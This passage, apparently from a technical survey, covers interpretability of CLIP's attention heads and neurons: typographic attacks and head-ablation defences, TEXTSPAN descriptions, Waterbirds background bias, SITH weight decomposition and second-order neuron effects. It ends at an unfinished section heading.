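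Captions are also limited because CLIP's image encoder computes the same vector whatever the user wants to know. The caption only changes what that vector is compared with. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes an instruction along with the picture. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to a sticker with a false category name. This suggests that it helps to give the encoder the instruction before it has finished processing the image.

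### Separating reading from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP learns the confusion from its training data, where the writing on products and signs often names the thing beside it. To test how closely the image encoder ties words to things, they used it without the text encoder, matching each ordinary photograph to the closest picture of a printed category name. This gave the right answer for 10.6% of ImageNet pictures, against 0.1% for random guessing.

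CLIP can also read meaningless strings of letters. The researchers printed 20,000 random strings as pictures and had CLIP match each picture to its string from among all 20,000. It matched 61.8% correctly, compared with 76.4% for real words. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of these strings, so it must have some ability to process letters without relying on meaning.

If reading is partly a separate ability, it may be possible to remove it. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W that maps CLIP's 512-number vectors to 256 numbers. The training moves the vector for a photograph with a printed word towards the vector for the same photograph without it, and moves the vectors for pictures that contain text away from the vectors for that text. A penalty on ‖I − WWᵀ‖ keeps W close to orthogonal, so it discards some directions and distorts the rest as little as possible. Without the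 penalty, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell to 12.9%.

On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, this "forget to spell" matrix raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, but it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 56.7% to 50.4%. The researchers also trained a matrix for the opposite purpose, which kept only 64 numbers. It recognised printed words better than the full vector did (91.9% versus 76.3%), but its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.2%. Reading and object recognition therefore depend on largely different directions in the joint image-text space.

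Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, tested how well the models understand the words they read. They used pairs of words with similar meanings but different spellings, and pairs with similar spellings but different meanings. Later layers were better at telling meanings apart, but mostly because they were better at telling spellings apart. Only the last block clearly separated words by meaning. This fits the 2021 catalogue, which covers neurons in the last convolutional layer, but the idea of neurons that respond to both a thing and its name is probably a poor description of how earlier layers process text.

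### The heads that carry written text

A projection is applied to the finished vector, so it doesn't show how the word got there. In a vision transformer, the letters first appear in the tokens for certain patches, so some attention heads must move information about the text from those tokens to the class token.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where this happens. They printed false category names on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and trained two simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. The word classifier did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% accuracy in every model. Attention layers tended to raise the accuracy of both classifiers, while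 MLP layers tended to lower it.

The team then scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained it, and computed

T = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

Here Aₜ(x) is the weight the head gives to patch t of picture x when it updates the class token. The factor 1(t) is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the class token, 0.4 to the patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches. Its score for that picture is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. In the smallest model, ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and all were in the second half of the network.

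A high score shows where a head gets its information but not whether that information affects the answer. Hufe and colleagues therefore went down the ranking, switching off one head after another. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the pictures with false labels, and they stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens unchanged.

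In a separate test, the researchers left the selected heads on but changed how much weight the heads gave to the class token itself. Giving the class token more weight, which leaves less for the patches, weakened the attacks, and giving it less weight strengthened them. This effect in both directions is strong evidence that these heads transmit the misleading word.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also responds to text that was already in the pictures before the experiment. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its total attention to the patches falls into two groups, and the pictures in the higher group contain text such as watermarks and copyright notices.

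### Gains, costs and a simpler rival

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after Hufe and colleagues switched off the selected heads. The attacked and clean pictures come from the same 100 ImageNet categories. In the reading test, CLIP had to match photographs of words to a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked pictures | Clean pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
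| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

On three collections of photographs with real written labels, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. The largest loss on clean pictures was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a set of aircraft types. Reading accuracy fell much more, and the team recommends these models only where misleading text is a bigger danger than being unable to read. But the larger models still read more than half of the words, so text must also reach the output by routes other than the selected heads.

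Diagnosing skin lesions seems not to require reading text in the picture. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model based on CLIP, on pictures with false diagnoses added as text. On one set of melanoma pictures, the added text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%. Switching them off also raised accuracy on the clean pictures slightly, to 84.4%.

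However, a much simpler defence works better. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team used a standard text detector to find the words in each picture and blurred them before CLIP processed it. This beat the head-based defence on attacked pictures for all five models, by 1.7 points for ViT-B and by 10.8 for ViT-G, and changed accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. Blurring takes extra computation for every picture, while the heads need to be selected only once. Still, anyone who only wants protection from misleading labels has little reason to look inside the model. The stronger case for *Dyslexify* is that it identifies the parts of the model that cause the error and confirms their role by changing them.

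The team did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, arguing that such a test is not feasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise a written word. But attackers don't seem to need gradients, since Goh and colleagues found some of their best attacks by trying out category names, and an attacker could do the same against a model with some heads switched off.

Others have since improved the selection of heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, take into account what a head picks up from a patch as well as how much weight it gives to the patch. They choose a random direction u in the head's output and compute for each patch j

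Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

where Aⱼ is the attention weight, Vⱼ is the patch's content along u, and F is the weighted average of that content over all tokens. If a head gives two patches a weight of 0.5 each and their contents are 3 and 1, then F is 2 and the patches get 0.5 and −0.5. This is the rate at which the head's output along u would change if it attended more to that patch. Liu and colleagues repeat the calculation for many random directions and select the heads whose positive values are concentrated on text.

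The search needs 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute. When both methods had equally little data, average accuracy over five models was higher than with *Dyslexify* on all four sets of attacked pictures. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 such pictures, it was 71.7% against 67.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about half a point. In ViT-H, intervening on four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, and intervening on 15 raised it to 76.3%, so a large part of the effect comes from very few heads.

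### How far newer models share the weakness

OpenAI's original models did especially badly among those that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. Its ViT-L/14 chose the object in 99.1% of the photographs when the word was covered but in only 40.1% when it was visible, which is worse than chance. Model size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. With the words visible, a ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered collection of web images reached 88.7%, while the same design reached only 71.2% when its training data had been filtered using OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Such a filter scores a picture of the caption's own words as a very good match, so it can pass the weakness on to the next model.

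Written words can also mislead language models that use a CLIP encoder to process pictures. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model with an OpenAI encoder, fell from 97.5% to 58.4% in the same test. The 34-billion-parameter version has the same encoder but fell only to 84.9%, so a stronger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8 points and GPT-4o less than 3. Both have since been superseded, but the weakness was already much smaller in some leading models by 2025.

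Switching off heads does little for models like these. Liu and colleagues tried it on seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, using multiple-choice questions about objects in pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. They call these gains "substantial" in their abstract, which is hard to justify when Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the seven, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. A likely reason for the small effect is that the language model receives the patch tokens directly. The token for a patch that shows part of a word contains that information from the start, so no head has to move it there.

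A model that answers questions about pictures usually needs to read as well. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs. Their benchmark asks about objects and about text in the same scenes, with and without misleading words. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an earlier version of LLaVA, answered 93.5% of the object questions correctly without the misleading words and 73.7% with them.

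Waseda and colleagues also tested a prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) that makes the model reason before it answers. On attacked pictures, it raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 68.3% to 78.7% but lowered the smaller version's from 73.7% to 71.4%. It also made both versions worse at reading text. Better prompts therefore help some of these models, but not reliably.

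Further training had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on object questions with misleading text, it got 98.1% of those questions right in testing, but its score for reading clean pictures fell from 49.5% to 30.3%. When they mixed in questions that required reading, it got 97.9% of the object questions with misleading text right, and its reading score rose to 53.3%. The same procedure added text to the training and test pictures, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of labels.

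## Describing attention heads in words and removing a misleading cue

Hufe and colleagues searched CLIP for heads that carry written text. Gandelsman and colleagues had earlier taken a more open approach, trying to describe in words whatever each head contributes. They then used the descriptions to make CLIP rely less on a picture's background. They worked with three OpenCLIP models, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

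### Splitting the image vector

The researchers split the attention part of the image vector further, by head and by token:

image vector = P(starting value) + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ c(i, l, h) + Σₗ P(MLP output of layer l)

c(i, l, h) = P αᵢ W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector for token i as it enters layer l. Head h multiplies it by a fixed matrix W and by the attention weight αᵢ that the class token gives to token i, and P maps the result into the joint image-text space. The sum of these terms over all tokens is one head's contribution to the image vector, while the sum over all layers and heads is the contribution of one image patch.

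Before applying P, the model normalises the class token by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record both numbers for each picture, treat the division as part of P, and spread the constant remainder equally over the terms. The split is therefore exact for each picture.

The researchers mean-ablated the terms to find out which ones matter. Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H. Ablating every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when they ablated those four as well.

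The MLPs and early layers may still matter, since the test left their effects through later heads in place. But researchers studying direct effects in ViT-L can narrow their search to the 64 heads in the last four layers.

### Choosing descriptions for a head

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TEXTSPAN to find phrases that account for how a head's contribution varies from picture to picture. The phrase that best matches its contribution to one picture is a poor guide to the head's general role.

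TEXTSPAN starts with a head's outputs for a large set of images and the text vectors for a pool of descriptions. It first removes from each text vector any part that lies outside the space spanned by the head's outputs. It then computes the dot product of every text vector with every output and picks the description whose dot products vary most across the images. Before choosing the next description, it removes the chosen direction from all the outputs and text vectors, so that the next one captures variation the earlier ones did not.

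Suppose a head's outputs have two dimensions, and its outputs for four pictures, minus their average, are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "maroon" at (0.8, 0.6) and "triangle" at (0, 1). The dot products with "red" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and their variance is (4 + 4) / 4 = 2. The variance is 1.46 for "maroon" and 0.5 for "triangle", so TEXTSPAN picks "red". The total variance of the outputs is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, of which "red" explains 80%.

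Removing the direction of "red" leaves the outputs (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It also shortens "maroon" to (0, 0.6) but leaves "triangle" unchanged. The variances are now 0.18 for "maroon" and 0.5 for "triangle", so "triangle" comes second, whereas a simple ranking would have put "maroon" there. Both vectors now point the same way and could explain the remaining 20% equally well, but "triangle" is chosen because its vector is longer.

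The researchers built the pool by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of photographs. When they noticed patterns such as colours or letters in the first results, they asked for more descriptions of that kind, and ended up with 3,498. These additions help TEXTSPAN describe a colour head precisely, but they also mean the pool best covers the patterns the researchers had already noticed.

### What the heads contribute

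For many heads, the top descriptions share a theme.

| Head in ViT-L | Some of its top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "Rectangular object" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Location |
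| Layer 21, head 7 | "A thimble", "Picture taken in Rwanda" | Unclear |

The counting head responds to both groups of people and written numbers, much as Goh and colleagues' neurons respond to both a thing and its name. When the researchers searched for similar pictures using only a colour head's contributions, the closest matches shared the original's colours. When they used a counting head instead, the closest matches had the same number of objects as the original.

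To test how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express and averaged out everything else in the image vector. ViT-L still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Although they present this as reducing a 768-dimensional vector to 60 dimensions, each head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions, so 60 descriptions cover nearly all of them regardless of what the descriptions mean. A more informative result is that the ChatGPT descriptions did better than the same number of common English words or random directions at every set size from 10 to 60.

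Splitting the contributions by patch provides a separate check. In a photograph of Paris, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contribute most to a location head's match with "Photo taken in Paris, France". The researchers also added up each patch's contributions over all heads to mark which patches match a category name. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods.

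### The Waterbirds experiment

Waterbirds is a dataset for testing whether a model relies on the background when it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Its creators pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier trained on these pictures can do well by using the background. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on them, so any reliance on the background must come from its web data.

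The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TEXTSPAN descriptions, manually marked the heads that seemed to represent a geographic location or a type of place, and mean-ablated their direct contributions, without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation.

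| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points, from 47.7% to 72.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. In ViT-H, worst-group accuracy rose by only 6 points.

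The results for the other groups suggest a different explanation. ViT-H recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, where the background should help, so it seems to favour the answer "landbird" in general. Removing location heads can't be expected to correct that, but it did reduce the effect of the background. The accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and on land shrank from 32.6 to 19.0 points, and the corresponding gap for landbirds shrank from 25.4 to 10.1. In ViT-L, the gaps shrank from 26.9 to 14.3 and from 47.1 to 22.0. The intervention roughly halved the effect of the background in both models, but worst-group accuracy also depends on how much a model favours one of the two answers.

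### Removing heads at random

As a baseline, the researchers ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy reached 52.3% in ViT-B, 57.7% in ViT-L and 37.0% in ViT-H. Random ablation therefore improved ViT-L by 10 points without using any knowledge of what the heads do.

Removing random heads may have helped for several reasons. Some of them may have been location heads. Removing almost any component can also shift the balance between "landbird" and "waterbird", which may help the worst group at the expense of another. Picking the best of five attempts by its test score also favours improvements that are due to chance. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) instead averaged five random removals of parts of heads, and worst-group accuracy fell from 47.9% to 45.1%. So random removal does not usually help,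 and the best of five is a demanding baseline. In ViT-L, removing the heads chosen from their descriptions beat that baseline by 15 points, which is good evidence that the descriptions had identified relevant heads. The 5-point margin in ViT-B is less convincing.

A better score after removing a head doesn't by itself confirm the head's description, because some heads are apparently unhelpful for a given task. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn, without describing any of them. They measured how often the right picture for a caption appeared among the top results. Suppressing the most harmful head raised this score from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing all the individually harmful heads raised it to 82.5%, and on separate test pictures it rose from 81.1% to 82.6%. The Waterbirds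 result is stronger evidence about what the removed heads represent, because the gains came mainly in the two groups where the background is misleading.

### Testing the correction on other pictures

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the Waterbirds experiment with their own setup. Removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H. The effect appeared again, although the gain for ViT-L was 17 points this time.

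They then removed the same heads for a harder test, CounterAnimal, which contains real photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Accuracy fell in all three models, from 54.8% to 52.6%, from 66.1% to 62.5% and from 72.7% to 71.4%, probably because the location heads also carry information that helps identify an animal. That information matters more with 1,000 answers than with two. Anyone who removes a head because of its description should therefore test the edited model on the kind of pictures it will have to classify.

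Yeo and colleagues also object that labelling heads by hand takes a lot of work and that two people may disagree about a list of descriptions. Their method compares correctly and wrongly classified birds on mismatched backgrounds and selects the heads that push towards the wrong answer. It needs some pictures labelled with both bird and background. In ViT-B, removing the selected heads harmed CLIP's ability to name the background much less than removing other heads did, which suggests that the selected heads link the background to a type of bird more than they represent the background itself. TEXTSPAN cannot show this difference, since it would describe both kinds of head with a list of places.

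Yet switching off the automatically selected heads worked no better overall than switching off those chosen by hand. Worst-group accuracy in the three models was 62.5%, 51.8% and 60.5% with automatic selection, and 62.3%, 61.8% and 58.7% with manual selection. Most of the new method's advantage came from a further step that strengthens heads useful for recognising birds, which raised worst-group accuracy to between 71% and 75%. Training a small additional network on Waterbirds raised it to between 83% and 88%. Since other methods are more accurate, the reason to edit heads is that it needs little or no training and lets people see what has changed.

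### Which models are easier to describe

Not every head has a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may represent nothing coherent, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads make sense only together. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares TEXTSPAN's choices with descriptions of the single direction in which a head's output varies most, and finds that some heads' roles are spread over several directions.

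In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) compared six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. They ran TEXTSPAN on the last four layers, labelled five heads by hand, and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. They then checked how many of each head's top five descriptions fitted its label. They concluded that larger models are generally more interpretable.

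Three of them, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), returned to the question a year later in *Pruning the Paradox*. They had three language models judge the descriptions and counted a description as fitting only if all three agreed. The table shows the percentage of heads that met each standard. The middle column is the sum of the shares that the 2025 paper gives for three, four and five fitting descriptions.

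| Model | At least three fit (2024) | At least three fit (2025) | All five fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44 | 75 | 17 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | 15 | 63 | 23 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35 | 79 | 21 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP | 17 | 77 | 27 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45 | 66 | 25 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP | 56 | 84 | 33 |

OpenCLIP's ViT-L comes first in every column, but few of the other results are consistent. Under the same standard, OpenCLIP's smallest model scores 15% in one year and 63% in the next. Under that standard, OpenAI's large model also scores below both of its smaller ones in the 2025 figures. The claim about size depends on only two large models and on how strictly someone judges the descriptions.

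The 2024 paper also measures how often heads share a label, and the larger models again do better, with less sharing. This measure is a weak sign of interpretability, because two heads that both represent colour can each be easy to understand.

*Pruning the Paradox* also tests whether the labels matter for what the model does. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the consistent heads, those with five fitting descriptions, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the heads with at most one fitting description lowered it only to 65.4%. Switching off random heads also lowered accuracy less than switching off the same number of consistent ones. However, six of this model's ten most consistent heads are in the last layer, while heads drawn at random from the rest are mostly in earlier layers, which have smaller direct effects. Part of the difference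 may therefore come from depth.

A narrower test avoids some of this problem. With only the location heads switched off, the same model's accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The consistent heads also contribute to social bias, as a later section discusses. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers have extended this kind of attribution to models other than CLIP.

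### Reading a head from its weights

TEXTSPAN describes a head by its outputs on a particular set of pictures, so a head for underwater scenes would go unnoticed if the set contained none. Gentile and colleagues avoid this by analysing the head's fixed matrix W, which determines what the head can pass on. The attention weights only determine which tokens the head takes its input from.

Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts. It rewrites the effect of W on a token's content z as

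W z = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ · z) vⱼ

Each part has a direction uⱼ that the head reads from the token, a direction vⱼ that it writes to the residual stream, and a strength σⱼ. If uⱼ · z is 0.5 and σⱼ is 4, the head adds 2vⱼ to its output. Setting σⱼ to zero removes this part without changing the others. The 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L have 64 parts each, or 4,096 in total.

To describe a part, SITH maps vⱼ into the joint image-text space and approximates it as a sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database with about 1.35 million entries. It picks the concepts one at a time, favoring candidates that match what the earlier picks left unexplained and that resemble those picks. Without the second criterion, the approximation is closer but the lists are less coherent.

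SITH's results often agree with TEXTSPAN's. For head 7 in layer 22, TEXTSPAN lists winter, spring and autumn scenes, and SITH's strongest part is about winter, with concepts such as "late december" and "winterwear". For head 4 in layer 20, TEXTSPAN lists groups of different sizes, and SITH's strongest part is about pairs, including "two girls" and "comedy duos". This agreement supports the labels because TEXTSPAN uses the heads' outputs and SITH uses their weights, although both rely on the same text encoder.

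SITH relies on some image data, although Gentile and colleagues call it fully "data-free". CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of their shared space, and SITH corrects for this by subtracting the average of each kind, using web pictures from the CC12M collection for the image average. Like TEXTSPAN, SITH also depends on its pool of concepts. ConceptNet gave closer approximations than three smaller pools, including TEXTSPAN's. It also contains words for nudity and violence, which TEXTSPAN's pool leaves out, so TEXTSPAN could not have described a head that represents them.

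Reading 4,096 lists by hand would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each one relates to backgrounds or locations. They then zeroed the strength of every part rated at least 3 out of 5. On Waterbirds, this raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads with TEXTSPAN gave 68.0% in their rerun, which set the heads' contributions to zero. The original experiment replaced those contributions with averages and reached 72.9%, so SITH's advantage in accuracy is doubtful. SITH does allow smaller changes, and it doesn't require anyone to label heads by hand.

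The other edits had much smaller effects. When the researchers strengthened the parts of CLIP related to a task and weakened the rest, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on types of flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. They also tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material by suppressing the parts related to it. When they searched for pictures with unsafe text, the matching safe picture appeared in the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. When they searched for captions with unsafe pictures, the matching safe caption appeared 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3% respectively.

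SITH can also show what further training changes. Gentile and colleagues trained ViT-L on flowers, pets or birds and found that the directions in its heads stayed almost the same. When they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, most parts matched concepts related to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" after training on flowers. In earlier layers, SITH's approximations are less accurate and its lists less coherent. One probable reason is that P is designed for the last layer's output, while an earlier head's output still has to pass through later layers.

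## Tracing what a neuron adds to the output

A person can read the descriptions of 64 attention heads, but each layer of a vision transformer has thousands of neurons, and they affect the image vector mainly through later heads. In their paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues developed a way to trace a neuron's contribution through those heads into the joint image-text space, where phrases can describe it.

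### Why two simpler measures fail

The simplest measure is a neuron's direct effect, but this contains very little information. Gandelsman and colleagues found in their earlier work on attention heads that replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages barely lowers accuracy.

An alternative is to switch the neuron off and measure how the final image vector changes. This change, called the indirect effect, includes the neuron's influence through every route in the network. But many neurons carry the same information. Suppose three neurons each raise a picture's similarity with "dog" by 0.01, and "dog" leads "cat" by 0.02. Switching off any one of them leaves "dog" ahead, so each seems unimportant, although switching off all three would put "cat" ahead.

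Later layers may also compute something different when an earlier part is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated, which is known as self-repair. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might have led to self-repair.

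### Following a neuron through later heads

The calculation relies on the residual stream being a sum. A neuron with activation pᵢ on token i adds pᵢw to that token, where w is the neuron's fixed vector. A later head multiplies the whole token by a matrix W and by the attention weight αᵢ that the class token gives to token i. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so the neuron's share of the head's output is αᵢpᵢWw, whatever else the token contains. The matrix P then maps this share into the joint space. Adding up the shares over all tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect:

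second-order effect = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ αᵢ) (P W w)

Each head has its own αᵢ and W. The first bracket is a number that depends on the picture. The second is a vector that depends only on the model's weights, so each neuron-head pair has one fixed vector.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch and 0 everywhere else. One later head gives this patch a weight of 0.5, and its fixed vector for the neuron is (0.3, 0.1). Another head gives the patch a weight of 0.1, and its fixed vector is (−0.1, 0.4). The neuron's second-order effect is then

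2 × 0.5 × (0.3, 0.1) + 2 × 0.1 × (−0.1, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.1) + (−0.02, 0.08) = (0.28, 0.18)

If the two attention weights were swapped in another picture, the result would be (−0.04, 0.42), which points in a very different direction even though the activation is still 2. So the formula doesn't guarantee that a neuron always pushes the image vector the same way.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any influence the neuron has on where later heads attend. It also leaves out any effect that passes through a later MLP. The researchers correct for the normalisation steps, which mostly add constant terms.

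### What the effects look like in ViT-B/32

Gandelsman and colleagues did most of their measurements on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. They mean-ablated the neurons' second-order effects one layer at a time, replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects on the output, so the heads in those attention layers read what the neurons have just added to the residual stream.

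Each neuron matters for only a few pictures. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with its average on all pictures except those where the effect was largest, but it dropped considerably when they did this only for each neuron's 100 largest effects. They estimated that each neuron has a significant effect on under 2% of pictures. Different neurons affect different pictures, so any one picture still involves dozens of them. In a few examples from layer 9, between 29 and 59 neurons had an unusually large effect.

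The researchers also tested whether a neuron pushes in a consistent direction. They took the pictures where its effect was largest and computed the first principal component of the effects, which is the direction along which they vary most. Then they replaced every effect with

x r + b

where r is that direction, b is the neuron's average effect and x is the amount for the picture in question. The replacement barely lowered accuracy in any layer. In layer 9, r explains 48.2% of the variance, so about half of the variation lies in other directions, but sorting ImageNet pictures hardly depends on it. A task with finer distinctions might depend on it more. For indirect effects, the first component explains only 11.0%.

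The pattern was similar in a larger model, ViT-L/14, although the effects were spread over more layers and removing any one layer's effects did less damage.

### What the model loses and what the neurons pass on

Averaging out the second-order effects of layer 9 left ViT-B/32 with an accuracy of 29.6%, compared with 52.3% when the indirect effects were averaged out. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, and they consider it an advantage that self-repair doesn't affect their measure.

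In the second-order test, the researchers subtract the neurons' second-order effect from the output and leave everything else as it was in the intact model. The indirect effect includes how later layers respond to the changed input, so it is the one to use for predicting what deleting the neurons would do. The second-order effect is the better measure of what the neurons pass on while the model is running normally.

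Research on language models suggests how the two can come apart. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair to be imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has a simple explanation. In each of four language models, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They then weakened this signal in steps until it was reversed. A backup component should stay at its usual level until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on. Most of the later components they examined instead changed in a straight line,

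contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, which means that they worked against the signal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron adds 5 to the score for an answer, and that a later component has γ = −2 and no contribution of its own. In the intact model they add 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the neuron removes both the 5 and the −2, so the score falls by only 3. The later component has stopped offsetting the neuron, which can look like compensation for its loss. If CLIP's later MLPs offset neurons in the same way, second-order effects overstate what the model would lose without the neurons, and indirect effects understate what the neurons pass on. Ahmad and colleagues tested only language models, so applying this to CLIP is still a guess.

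Two other studies provide some evidence of compensation in vision models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from a hybrid vision model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The amount of compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to turn the direct contributions of heads in CLIP's ViT-bigG/14 into pictures. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input generally changed the output more, but removing some of these heads made little difference. The researchers suspect the Hydra effect, but they did not measure whether other heads changed, and duplication between heads would produce the same result.

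Later work also tries to cover the routes through MLPs that the second-order formula leaves out. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained a substitute for CLIP's MLPs that builds each MLP's output from contributions by that layer and earlier ones. It captured 85 to 95% of the variance in two CLIP models, and contributions from only four of the 12 layers were enough to keep the original accuracy. This method traces layers rather than CLIP's own neurons, and it describes CLIP only as well as the substitute imitates it.

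### Describing a neuron with a sum of texts

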